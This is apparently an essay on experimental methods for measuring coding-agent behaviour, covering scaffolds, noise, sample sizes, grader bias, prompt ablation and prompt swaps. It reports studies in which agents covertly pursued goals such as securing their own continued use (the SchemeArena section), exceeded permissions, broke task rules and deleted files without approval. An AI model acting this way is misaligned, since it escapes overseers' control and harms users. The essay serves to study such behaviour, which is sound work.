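Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) measured the size of this problem in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, using 143,209 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work on a task) from 125 configurations of 117 models. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the native editing tool in a generic scaffold, compared with 92.4% in Claude Code. The native tool's share of file reads rose from 5.5% to 90.5%. The model had mostly switched tools, but anyone who counted tool calls would think it had begun to edit and read far more.

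GPT-5.5 changed less between scaffolds. It made 69.0% of its edits through Python scripts in the generic scaffold and 54.6% in Codex, where it made 30.9% with the native tool. A habit that persists across scaffolds is more likely to come from training, although Codex's own prompt could also encourage it.

To compare agents across scaffolds, Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a program that classifies each action by its effect. Its ten categories are exploring the project's folders, searching, reading a file, changing a file, running tests, inspecting the changes made so far, building or installing packages, other operations, actions that do not touch the project, and unknown. From these they calculated six measures:

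- the total number of actions;
- the share of actions spent exploring, searching and reading;
- the number of changes to files other than tests;
- the number of test runs;
- the number of times the agent repeated a failed command immediately;
- the number of actions after the last productive step, meaning a change to the code or a passing test.

On a sample of 500 actions, the classifier matched the consensus of six leading models 82.4% of the time for the main category, but only 68.8% of the time for the type of change to a file. If it misses more edits in Python scripts than in native tool calls, it will undercount the edits of models that use scripts more often. Researchers using such a classifier should check its accuracy in each configuration.

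The study used these measures to compare 60 pairs of configurations that shared a scaffold, used different models and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two of the six measures, and 58 differed on at least three. On one task, which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts, Opus averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while Sol averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs. Because agents with equal success rates can behave differently, an experimenter interested in conduct has to measure it directly.

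Agents that share a scaffold may still differ in reasoning effort as well as weights. In the generic scaffold, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at extra-high effort, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 42.8 at high effort. Changing GPT-5.5's effort setting was enough to close the gap, so the lower count at medium effort does not show that Anthropic trains its models to be more thorough.

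Effort also changes some behaviours much more than others. Between low and extra-high effort, the number of actions Claude Opus 4.8 took in Claude Code rose from 31.3 to 54.4. It inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at extra-high. The number of test runs rose only from 4.7 to 5.4, which could be due to chance. Matching effort levels by name doesn't fully solve the problem either, because each company defines its own levels and "high" may mean different things for Claude and GPT. Running each model at two or more levels shows whether a conclusion depends on the level chosen.

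### How much identical runs differ

To measure the noise floor, Badertdinov and Golubev took four of each configuration's five runs on each task and randomly split them into two pairs. They then compared the two halves with the same statistical test they used to compare different models, and repeated this with 100 random splits for each configuration.

| Measures that differ | Identical configurations | Different models, similar success |
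|---|---|---|
| At least one of six | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

The 30.5% is close to what the test should produce. A 95% confidence interval wrongly excludes zero about 5% of the time, so six independent measures would give at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% of comparisons. Individual measures in the study had false alarm rates of around 6%. An experimenter who examines six behaviours and reports whichever one differs will therefore find a spurious difference between identical agents almost a third of the time. Naming the main behaviour in advance avoids this, as does requiring several measures to differ.

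Much of the variation arises because small differences early in a run grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each configuration ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Each configuration's success rate varied across its ten runs by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. In one example, two runs of the same model produced identical text for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched one file on the assumption that it was the right one, and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

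Those two runs had a temperature of 0, at which the software always picks the most probable token. Outputs can still differ between runs because rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, and a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 made runs diverge later but did not make success rates more stable. It also lowered one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Experimenters who choose temperature 0 to reduce noise may therefore change the behaviour they want to study without reducing the noise.

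*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about temperature after running each configuration 30 times. It compared ten reasoning strategies on one model, and twelve models with direct prompting, over six kinds of task. When one run of each was compared on a question-answering test, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival only 77% of the time, and the best model outscored its nearest rival 88% of the time. Clearer prompts and more reliable extraction of answers raised average scores but did not change the spread between runs.

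When Potatmitis and colleagues broke down the variation in results on individual questions, differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1%. Roughly a quarter remained unexplained by the question, the system or anything else they recorded. This suggests that few runs were consistently better or worse across questions, and that much of the noise probably comes from results on individual questions changing between runs. Such noise partly cancels out over many questions, but it can be very large on a single one. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, reports that one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, even though the software started in the same state each time.

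### How many runs an experiment needs

Suppose a behaviour occurs in about 30% of runs, and an experimenter makes 200 independent runs in each cell, meaning each combination of model and prompt. The standard error of one cell's rate, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points.

A difference between two cells contains the error of both, so its standard error is √2 times that of one cell, or 4.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 9 points. An interaction is calculated from four cells, so its standard error is twice that of one cell, or 6.5 points, and its margin is 13 points.

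| Runs per cell | Margin for a difference | Margin for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±18 points | ±25 points |
| 200 | ±9 points | ±13 points |
| 800 | ±4.5 points | ±6 points |

Halving a margin takes four times as many runs. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a difference also takes four times as many runs in total, because there are four cells instead of two and each needs twice as many runs. In the earlier example with rates of 40%, 15%, 20% and 10%, the interaction was 15 points. With 100 runs per cell, its margin would be 15.4 points, so the experimenter could not rule out zero interaction. With 200 runs per cell, the margin would be 10.9 points.

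An effect exactly as large as the margin has only about a 50% chance of being detected. For an 80% chance, the true effect must be about 1.4 times the margin, which at 200 runs per cell means 13 points for a difference and 18 for an interaction. A convenient approximation for comparing two averages is

runs per configuration ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference to detect)².

With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a two-point difference requires 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference requires 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so the smaller difference requires 18,000 attempts per agent.

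Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured run-to-run variation on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The program's score is the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

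Their data also contain an interaction, in which moving to a larger GLM model raised the score by 0.0152 in Pi but by only 0.0055 in OpenCode. The difference between those gains was 3.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from a later year, Pi's extra gain was no longer distinguishable from noise. About 50 runs per cell were enough to detect this interaction, but not to show that it would hold on new data.

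Differences in rare behaviour are even harder to measure. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, with zero to five of these among each pairing's 52 runs. Even if someone had chosen in advance to compare the two most extreme pairings, a difference at least as extreme as zero versus five would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Violations can also distort other results. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so an experimenter who kept only each agent's best result would have favoured rule-breaking.

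### Using the same tasks in every cell

The margins above assume independent runs, but repeated runs on one task usually are not independent, because some tasks provoke a behaviour and others don't. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed their permissions. Among tasks on which an agent did so at least once in four runs, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. The overall rate had a standard deviation between runs of less than two percentage points for every model, but those runs repeated the same tasks, and a different set of tasks could give a different rate.

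Suppose a behaviour appears in 85% of runs on about 35% of tasks and never on the others, for an overall rate of 30%. Running 50 tasks four times each again gives 200 runs per cell. If the two cells use different tasks, the margin of error for the difference is about 16 points instead of 9, because the 200 runs contain only as much information as 60 independent ones.

If both cells use the same 50 tasks, the experimenter can calculate the difference on each task and then average those differences, so that variation in how provocative the tasks are cancels out. The margin falls to about 4 points in the best case, where the same tasks provoke both configurations equally. It will usually be larger in real experiments, because a new prompt or model can also change which tasks provoke the behaviour.

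The same method works for an interaction, as long as every task appears in all four cells. When calculating the margin, the experimenter should treat the task as the unit, for example by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole tasks and recording how much the average changes. Treating all 200 runs as separate observations would ignore the clustering of runs by task. A few repeats per task are enough to estimate the noise floor. After that, new tasks usually add more information than further repeats.

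### Errors by automated graders

Many behaviours, such as flattery or evasiveness, have no simple test, so researchers ask another model to judge the transcripts. If the grader's error rates are the same in every cell, its errors mainly shrink the measured differences. For example, if it detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a real difference of 20 points will appear as 17.

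Grading errors that depend on the configuration are more dangerous because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of runs, and the grader detects 90% of those cases for each. If it wrongly flags 2% of model A's harmless transcripts but 8% of model B's, the measured rates will be 10.8% and 16.2%. More runs will reduce the margin of error around these rates but won't correct the bias.

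In the even-handedness evaluation's main validity check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgments and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But disagreement varied across the models being graded. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the gap between the Claude and GPT-5 graders was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them only noted that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down.

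Both readings of the grading instructions are defensible, but the choice between them affects Llama 4's score more than the others'. It could also affect a test of prompts. If a system prompt that urges neutrality produces more of these noncommittal answers, the prompt might seem to help with one grader and do harm with the other. To check for this, people can label a random sample of transcripts from every cell, without knowing which model or prompt produced them, and use the labels to estimate the grader's error rates for each cell.

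## Removing or editing the system prompt

The simplest way to find out what a system prompt does is to remove all or part of it and run the same tasks again, which is called *prompt ablation*. Everything else must stay fixed, which is difficult because deleting instructions also shortens the prompt and may remove information the agent needs to work.

### Choosing a baseline

An experimenter can compare the full prompt with no prompt, with the shortest prompt that lets the agent work, or with a neutral prompt of equal length.

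| Baseline | What the difference from the full prompt includes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Everything the prompt does, including its length and any information the agent needs | The agent may fail at the task or misunderstand it |
| Shortest working prompt | All instructions beyond the minimum, and their length | Even a minimal prompt may influence the behaviour |
| Neutral prompt of equal length | The content of the instructions | No text is completely neutral |

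*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a prototype coding agent with a system prompt of only 33 lines. One instruction is to run the tests when a task involves fixing or confirming something, so the prompt is a poor baseline for studying how often agents run tests, although it might suit a study of politeness. Experimenters should check a minimal prompt for anything that could affect the behaviour they are studying.

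Matching length matters because longer text can affect a model regardless of its content. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, gave twelve open-weight models a news classification task with and without worked examples, which made the prompts five to eight times as long. He measured how far the examples shifted each model's internal state at the point where it answers, then replaced them with random text of the same length. The random text produced a shift 79% as large as the examples did in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 14% as large in IBM's Granite 8B. Attributing the whole shift to the content of the examples would therefore be a much larger error for Llama than for Granite.

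Ovcharov measured internal states and used prompts that contained examples rather than instructions, so the result doesn't prove that a longer system prompt changes an agent's behavior. It is still a reason to check, as a study of political personas did with a length-matched control. Random text also differs from real instructions in vocabulary and grammar, so ordinary prose about an irrelevant subject is probably a better filler for a system prompt.

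Testing both a short and a long replacement for a system prompt separates the effect of its length from the effect of its content. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does this with a model's earlier replies in a conversation, replacing them with a short neutral text, and then with the same text repeated to match the original's word count. The long replacement differs from the original in content and from the short one mainly in length.

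Neutral instructions are hard to write. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make choices for a simulated user. Changing only the user's attitude to risk in the prompt could also change whether the models chose a tangerine phone case or a pewter one. Adding that the user had no colour preference did not fix this. Across 477 test scenarios, which paired colour with risk and sound with time preference, clear shifts remained in 38–76% of scenarios, depending on the model, when the prompt explicitly stated neutrality. Stating a definite preference reduced that to under 4%.

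An experimenter therefore cannot hold a behaviour constant by telling the model to be neutral about it. The phone cases also show that deleting a role description may change choices the description does not mention.

### Why an agent without its prompt may be untypical

Without its usual system prompt, an agent may not know which folder to work in, whether it has permission to act, or whether anyone is there to answer questions. If it stops to ask before deleting a file, it may be confused about the task rather than cautious about files. Its behaviour without the prompt is therefore not necessarily its "true" behaviour, and users of the product would never see it in that state.

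Counting how many answers change when part of a prompt is removed can make essential information seem almost irrelevant, as an example in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) shows. A model had to solve a puzzle about workers' production rates, and its usual answer was 1. The experiment removed each of three parts of the prompt in turn and drew five answers each time. Removing the instruction to convert units changed all five answers, mostly to 60. Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' rates left the model with nothing to calculate, but changed only one of the five answers, because the model gave small generic numbers that usually happened to match the original answer.

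Research on neural networks and other systems has found that removing a component can overstate or understate its importance. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) reviews work in which removal overstates a part's importance because the rest of the system receives input it doesn't normally get. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) cites work in which removal understates a part's importance because the remaining parts compensate. Removing parts of a prompt can presumably cause both errors. Deleting a workflow block may leave the agent unable to do the task, while deleting a safety rule may change nothing because a tool description repeats it.

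The experimenter should report task success alongside the behaviour being studied. If deleting the prompt cuts success from 80% to 20%, a change in how often the agent asks permission is hard to interpret. If success stays the same and the change is similar when measured against two or three baselines, the result is much more convincing.

### Removing or rewriting one block

Removing the whole prompt does not show which part mattered. To find out, the experimenter can divide it into blocks, such as role, goals, workflow, safety rules and tone, and remove one at a time.

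*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) removes individual blocks from prompts that an automatic method had optimised. Removing the role block raised the score by 0.021 on SQuAD v2, a reading test, but lowered it by 0.074 on T-Eval, a test of tool use, so a block's value can depend on the task. Removing the response format lowered both scores. The optimiser had kept wording that scored well on these tasks, so deletions were more likely to lower scores than they would be with a handwritten prompt.

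A block can only matter on tasks where it is relevant. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a task that seemed ideal for testing a search tool until an agent worked through 41 turns without using it. She excluded the task from the comparison because both versions of the agent had in effect received the same treatment. Tasks with nothing to delete can't be used to measure the effect of a rule about deleting files. The experimenter should choose the relevant tasks before seeing the results, based on the tasks themselves. Keeping only the runs in which the agent considered deleting something would bias the comparison, because the rule may affect how often the agent considers it.

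Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Jarmak cites Tank and Nama (2026), who compared agents with and without written skills over nearly 6,000 runs. The most successful skills did better mainly because they caused fewer failures on tasks that the agent could already do. A safety block might likewise prevent deletions on some tasks and cause them on others. Results for each task would show these changes even if the average stayed the same.

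An experimenter can also rewrite a block instead of deleting it, for example by changing "never delete files" to "avoid deleting files". Deletion tests whether the agent needs the block, while rewriting tests whether the wording matters. The two tests can give very different results. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports a similar difference in teams of agents. Removing the agent that writes code lowered the success rate by more than 60 percentage points in two kinds of team, but optimising that agent's prompt raised it by only two or three. A prompt block might likewise be essential but hard to improve.

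### When two blocks do the same job

Removing one block at a time doesn't reveal a block's effect when another block produces the same behavior. Suppose an agent's safety rules require it to ask before deleting files, and its workflow block requires it to list planned deletions and wait for approval. The first column of rates below shows what happens if either block is enough to make the agent ask. The second shows what happens if both are needed, perhaps because the safety rules require approval for "risky actions" and the workflow block defines the term.

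| Blocks in the prompt | Deletes without asking, if either block is enough | Deletes without asking, if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 10% |
| Safety rules only | 10% | 40% |
| Workflow only | 10% | 40% |
| Neither | 40% | 40% |

If either block alone is enough to lower the rate from 40% to 10%, removing one from the full prompt leaves the rate at 10%, so each seems useless. A developer who deleted both on that evidence would raise the rate to 40%. Adding either block to a prompt with neither lowers the rate by 30 points. Those two effects add up to 60 points, but the blocks together lower the rate by only 30.

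If both blocks are necessary, removing either one raises the rate by 30 points, while adding either one alone has no effect. With only two blocks, testing both removals and additions therefore reveals both patterns. With more blocks, the experimenter can start by removing all of them together. If the effects of removing each block separately do not add up to the effect of removing them all, the blocks interact.

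This kind of overlap is common. Claude Code's guidance on tools used to appear in both its system prompt and its tool descriptions. In *ModelLens* (2026), which predicts how well a model will suit a task, a model's name and its written description were each useful alone, but each added much less when the other was present. Deleting one input at a time hid this overlap, while Shapley values revealed it because they average each input's effect over many combinations of inputs.

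Overlap between parts of a prompt also makes a small effect hard to interpret. *CuriousTogether* (2026), a study of conversations between models, reports that cutting parts of its prompt changed performance only slightly on most tasks. It infers that performance depends more on the underlying model and how the models interact than on the removed text. That may be right, but the results would look the same if the remaining text had the same effect as the text that was cut.

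### Testing combinations of blocks

A *factorial design* tests combinations of blocks instead of single changes. If each of k blocks can be present or absent, there are 2ᵏ possible prompts, or cells, so five blocks give 32 cells and ten give 1,024. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses a full 32-cell design that crosses two system prompts with every combination of four features of the user's wording.

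A factorial design has more cells, but it estimates each block's effect more precisely from the same number of runs. Suppose the behaviour occurs in about 30% of runs and the budget allows 800 independent runs. Removing five blocks one at a time takes six cells, one for the full prompt and one for each removal, with about 133 runs each. The 95% margin for each block's effect is then ±11 points. A full factorial design has only 25 runs per cell, but half of the 800 runs include the safety rules, and the same is true of every other block, so the margin falls to ±6 points.

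Removing one block from the full prompt shows how the deployed agent would behave without it, whereas the factorial design averages a block's effect over every combination of the others, including many prompts that no developer would use. In the example where either block is enough, the rate averages 10% with the safety rules and 25% without them, so the rules lower it by 15 points on average. The factorial design also measures the 30-point interaction between the two blocks, with a margin of ±13 points.

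A *fractional factorial design* uses only some of the cells. With five blocks, the experimenter can run only the prompts that contain an odd number of blocks, which are the full prompt, the ten prompts with three blocks and the five with one. Each block still appears in half of these 16 cells. For any two blocks, four cells contain both, four contain only the first, four contain only the second and four contain neither. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) cuts 32 cells to 16 in a similar way to test five changes to the design and training of small language models.

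The drawback is *aliasing*, which means that certain effects cannot be separated from each other using only the chosen cells. In the 16-cell design, the interaction between any two blocks cannot be separated from the interaction among the other three. This matters little if three-way interactions are small, as experimenters usually assume.

Cutting the design to eight cells is riskier. One such design includes the tone block only when the safety rules and workflow block are both present or both absent. Suppose tone has no effect, and the rate of unapproved deletions is 10% with either or both of the other blocks and 40% with neither. Half of the cells with the tone block then have a rate of 10% and half have 40%, for an average of 25%. The cells without it all have exactly one of the other two blocks, so their average is 10%. Tone appears to raise the rate by 15 points, but the whole difference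 comes from the overlap between the other two blocks' effects.

When there are many candidate instructions, even a fraction of the possible combinations can be too many to test. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 prompt components, which have 32,768 possible combinations, by testing only prompts that contain exactly three of them. There are 455 such prompts, and it selects a balanced subset. The restriction is based on evidence that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. For the same reason, a component that works well alongside two others may have less effect in a prompt with all 15.

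### Removing a persona on a simulated island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Thirteen Claude Code agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there. They built towers, laid out patterns on the ground and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Their instructions included a persona file that called the agent "naturally curious" and easily bored, which might explain this activity.

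Cloos and colleagues reran five Claude Code agents for 30 hours without the persona file. They also cut their additions to the system prompt to a line about the workspace and a command for fetching the island's controls. They saw no clear difference in the agents' range of activities.

A lot of text remained. The agents apparently kept Claude Code's default prompt, and whenever they stopped, they received an automatic message to continue doing whatever they wanted. They also kept memory files with instructions to record techniques and label untested ideas as hypotheses, which could itself encourage experiments. The result therefore applies only to the persona and the added prompt, and doesn't show what the agents would do without any encouragement.

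The five agents show that Claude Opus 4.7 can behave this way without the persona, but five is too few to rule out an effect of the persona. Even a large effect on one activity could easily go unnoticed. For example, eight of the original thirteen agents climbed the Spire, the island's highest point. If only one of the five had done so, the rate would have dropped from 62% to 20%, but chance alone would produce a result at least that low about one time in seven.

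The length of the runs does not make up for this, because what an agent does in one hour depends on its notes from earlier hours. For example, one of the original thirteen wrote that climbing was a dead end and never stepped onto a raised platform.

The measure is also coarse. A model read each agent's memory files and checked them against a fixed list of 20 activities and techniques, plus a category for anything else. Removing the persona could have changed how often the agents built towers, or how they wrote about them, without changing the measured range of activities.

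Cloos and colleagues also gave the full persona and prompt to five Codex agents running GPT-5.5 and five Kimi Code agents running Kimi K2.6. Both groups had a much narrower range of activities than the Claude Code agents, and only one Codex agent reported building a tower. The persona was evidently not enough to produce the same variety in every agent. These agents differed from Claude Code in their scaffolds and default prompts as well as their models, so we can't attribute the difference in activities to the weights alone.

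### Adding a goal in SchemeArena

Adding text to a prompt can have a much larger effect. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks in 400 invented workplace scenarios and measured how often each agent covertly pursued a long-term goal beyond the task, such as securing its own continued use. The study varied several factors, including whether the instructions explicitly contained such a goal.

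Without the goal or any of the other added factors, the rates for the five models ranged from 21.7% to 31.9%. Adding the goal raised the rate to 81.2% for Qwen3-8B, 79.1% for Qwen3-32B, 75.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74.4% for o1, an increase of at least 42 points for each. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini also rose sharply.

All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current models may have very different rates. Ruan and colleagues also kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had misbehaved in it during a trial run, and three of those four were among the models they later tested. This selection raises the rates, and Ruan and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates of how often deployed agents misbehave. When they tested Qwen3-32B on 50 scenarios drawn before the selection, its rate was 0% without the goal and 50% with it. Both rates were lower than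 in the selected scenarios, but the increase was about as large.

The grading is another reason for caution. Qwen3-32B judged the transcripts and could see the system prompt, so an explicit goal there might have made it more likely to interpret an ambiguous action as misconduct. In a check against human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and its recall was 100%. This combination is possible only if it flagged every transcript in the check, so the check provides no evidence that it can recognise innocent behaviour. It flagged far fewer transcripts without the goal, so it does not flag everything, and grading errors alone seem unlikely to explain an increase this large. But the exact percentages are uncertain.

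### What an ablation on one model leaves open

An ablation on model A measures the effect of prompt a on that model, Y(A, a) − Y(A, no prompt). The gap between two products is Y(A, a) − Y(B, b). Even an exact measurement of the first quantity can't identify what causes the second, because it doesn't involve model B.

In SchemeArena, the goal text raised the rate by more than 42 points in each of four models, and with the goal present, their rates were within seven points of each other. Despite this large effect, the text cannot by itself explain the differences between the models, because they all received it.

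Suppose a deployed agent, A, deletes files without asking in 40% of runs, and removing the line "work without waiting for confirmation" from its system prompt lowers this to 10%. Agent B deletes files without asking in 20% of runs. If agent B's prompt contains the same line, the presence of that line can't explain the difference between the two agents. Model A may follow the line more literally, or something else in agent B's prompt may make model B less likely to do this.

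If removing each agent's native prompt lowers model A's rate by 30 points and model B's by 15, prompt a may be the stronger prompt, or model A may be more responsive to prompts in general. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to run model B with prompt a and model A with prompt b.

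## Giving each model the other's system prompt

In a *prompt swap*, an experimenter runs each model with the other model's native prompt. Adding these pairings to the two native ones fills every cell of the two-by-two table and shows whether a behaviour follows the prompt or the model.

### Running the swap

Both models should run in the same scaffold, with the same tools, tasks and starting files. OpenCode is convenient because it accepts a custom system prompt. But it normally picks a prompt based on the model's name, so the experimenter has to check the logs to confirm that the custom prompt replaced the default one.

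It helps to add a third column, in which both models receive a common prompt.

| | Prompt a | Prompt b | Common prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Native | Swapped | Common |
| Model B | Swapped | Native | Common |

The common prompt helps show which native prompt caused a change. Suppose model A deletes files without asking in 40% of runs with prompt a and 15% with prompt b. Prompt a might encourage deletions, or prompt b might discourage them. If the rate with a short common prompt is 38%, prompt b is probably discouraging deletions. If it is 16%, prompt a is probably encouraging them.

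With 50 tasks and four repeats of each, six cells require 1,200 runs. A script should shuffle the order of all 1,200 before the first one starts, so that any change on a provider's servers is spread across the cells.

Some researchers instead move a model into another company's whole product. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 trials that pair each of four scaffolds with both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They will measure how often an agent opens a relevant *skill*, a file of instructions for one kind of task. Claude Code and Codex CLI do not support each other's programming interfaces, so the mixed pairings run through a translation service, while the native pairings connect directly. If the service garbled some replies, it would harm only the mixed pairings and make the native ones seem better matched than they are. OpenCode and Pi connect directly to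 both models, so their results provide a check on this problem.

Lee and colleagues keep each model at the default reasoning effort of its own company's product, which is medium for Sonnet and low for Sol. Each model's effort therefore stays the same when its scaffold changes, but the two models differ in effort as well as in weights.

Even a shared set of tools may favour one model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that no set of tools was best for every model it tested. Repeating the swap with different tools would show whether the conclusion depends on them.

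### Adapting a prompt to its new model

Native prompts often refer to things that exist only in their own product. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026), a post by the software company nilenso, gives examples. Claude Code's prompt encourages the model to use a tool called AskUserQuestion, which another scaffold may lack. One version of Codex's prompt begins "You are GPT-5.2 running in the Codex CLI", which would be false if the prompt were given to Claude.

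Deleting the sentences about a missing tool is easiest, but it can also remove the instruction under study. Claude Code's prompt encourages the model to ask for clarification in the same passage that introduces AskUserQuestion. If an experimenter deleted that passage and GPT then asked few questions, they might wrongly conclude that Claude's habit of asking came from its weights. Giving every combination of model and prompt a tool that does the same job, and changing only the tool's name in the prompt, is better.

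Identity lines need similar care because they can also describe a role. Claude Code's opening line calls the model an "interactive agent that helps users", and Codex's calls it a "coding agent". Replacing only the model's name avoids a false statement and keeps the role and most of the original text.

Other lines should stay even if they seem odd. Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5, which Willison quoted in April 2026, forbid the model to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, presumably to correct a habit of that model. Removing this line because Claude lacks the habit would mean choosing which parts of the prompt to test.

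The experimenter must also name the prompt's version. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 contained a rule against committing code and that its prompt for GPT-5.5 did not. A prompt-swap experiment that measured unrequested commits could therefore give different results depending on which version it used.

A prompt captured from a live session may contain the user's settings. In *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, the presentation-software company Tosea.ai describes giving GPT-5.5 a Claude Code prompt and asking it for a random animal 40 times. Thirty of the answers were in Chinese, at least partly because the captured prompt included a user's language preference. The model also answered "blue" all 40 times when asked for a random colour. Tosea.ai argues that the language setting does not undermine this result, but only a rerun without the setting could confirm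 that.

The same test included meaningless filler about as long as Codex's prompt. On the test's scale, a model typically scores 0.14 against itself and 0.46 against a different model. The filler shifted GPT-5.5's answers by 0.355, while the Codex prompt shifted them by 0.161. The filler shifted gpt-4o-mini's answers by only 0.066. Swapping prompts of unequal length could therefore affect one model far more than another, whatever the prompts contain.

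The experimenter should log the text before and after every edit, and run the donor (the model the prompt came from) with both the original and the edited prompt. If its behaviour changes, the edits have altered something important, and undoing them one at a time will show which edit was responsible. The experimenter should also run the recipient with and without each edit that can be reversed in the shared scaffold, such as a changed identity line, because an edit that doesn't affect GPT may affect Claude.

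### How far the behaviour moves

A *normalised shift* expresses the result of a swap as a fraction of the original gap between the agents:

normalised shift = (recipient's rate after the swap − recipient's own baseline) / (donor's baseline − recipient's own baseline).

Each baseline is a model's rate with its native prompt. In the earlier two-by-two example, where the swap takes model A from 40% to 15% and model B from 10% to 20%, the shifts are

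- model A: (15 − 40) / (10 − 40) = 0.83
- model B: (20 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.33.

Model A moves 83% of the way to model B's behaviour when given B's system prompt, while model B moves 33% of the way to A's behaviour when given A's prompt. These are the same percentages that came from changing the prompt first or the model first. The difference between them, 0.5, is the 15-point interaction divided by the 30-point gap. The normalised shift contains no information beyond the four rates, but it puts behaviours measured in different units, such as deletions and words per answer, on a common scale.

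A value of 0 means the recipient did not change, and 1 means it reached the donor's baseline. A value above 1 means it went past that baseline, and a negative value means it moved in the opposite direction.

Negative values can arise when a prompt compensates for a model's habit. In the earlier example about skipping tests, model A's rate is 12% with its own firm instructions and 40% with prompt b, while model B's is 10% with its own prompt and 4% with prompt a. The shifts are −14 for model A and −3 for model B. The negative signs show that each model moves away from the other's baseline, but the sizes are uninformative because the denominator is only two points.

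Close baselines also make the ratio very sensitive to chance. Suppose the recipient's rate rises from 20% to 25% after the swap and the donor's baseline is 22%. The shift is 2.5, but it would be −5 if the donor's measured baseline happened to be 19%. Even with the 30-point gap in the main example, 200 independent runs per cell give margins of error of about ±0.20 for model A's shift and ±0.22 for model B's.

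*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to study models that take over each other's work. It reports the ratio only when the baselines differ by at least a quarter of a standard deviation and by more than 0.04 in the feature's own units. When the gap is too small, the experimenter can still report the change in percentage points.

### Claude Opus 4.5 with Codex's prompt

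*How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (2026), by Breunig and a co-author at nilenso, describes a system prompt swap from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 worked on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, with either Claude Code's system prompt or Codex's. With Claude Code's prompt, the model tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. With Codex's, it read the documentation first, worked out the problem and then wrote the solution in one go. The post reports that this pattern held across many problems.

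Every combination of model and prompt solved the chosen tasks, so the change in workflow was not a side effect of one agent failing. But the equal success weakens the post's broader claim that the system prompt determines whether an agent reaches the performance its model allows. These tasks may have been too easy to show such an effect. A prompt written for another model can make performance worse. *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, a page on Gwern.net, describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models could not do the simplest copyediting. The cause was an old system prompt the user had written for ChatGPT.

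Breunig and his co-author don't report the number of tasks or runs, error bars, or a rule for classifying a workflow as iterative. Two runs of the same configuration can also differ, so one contrasting pair proves little. A pattern over many problems is better evidence, but readers can't judge how consistent the pattern was without counts.

The post is also unclear about which scaffold the agents used. It introduces the experiment by saying that OpenCode accepts custom prompts, but then describes both agents as running "the Claude Code harness". If they ran in Claude Code, its tool descriptions were probably still included alongside Codex's prompt. According to nilenso, Anthropic had moved some of its guidance on when to act without asking into those descriptions, so the model may have received parts of both companies' instructions.

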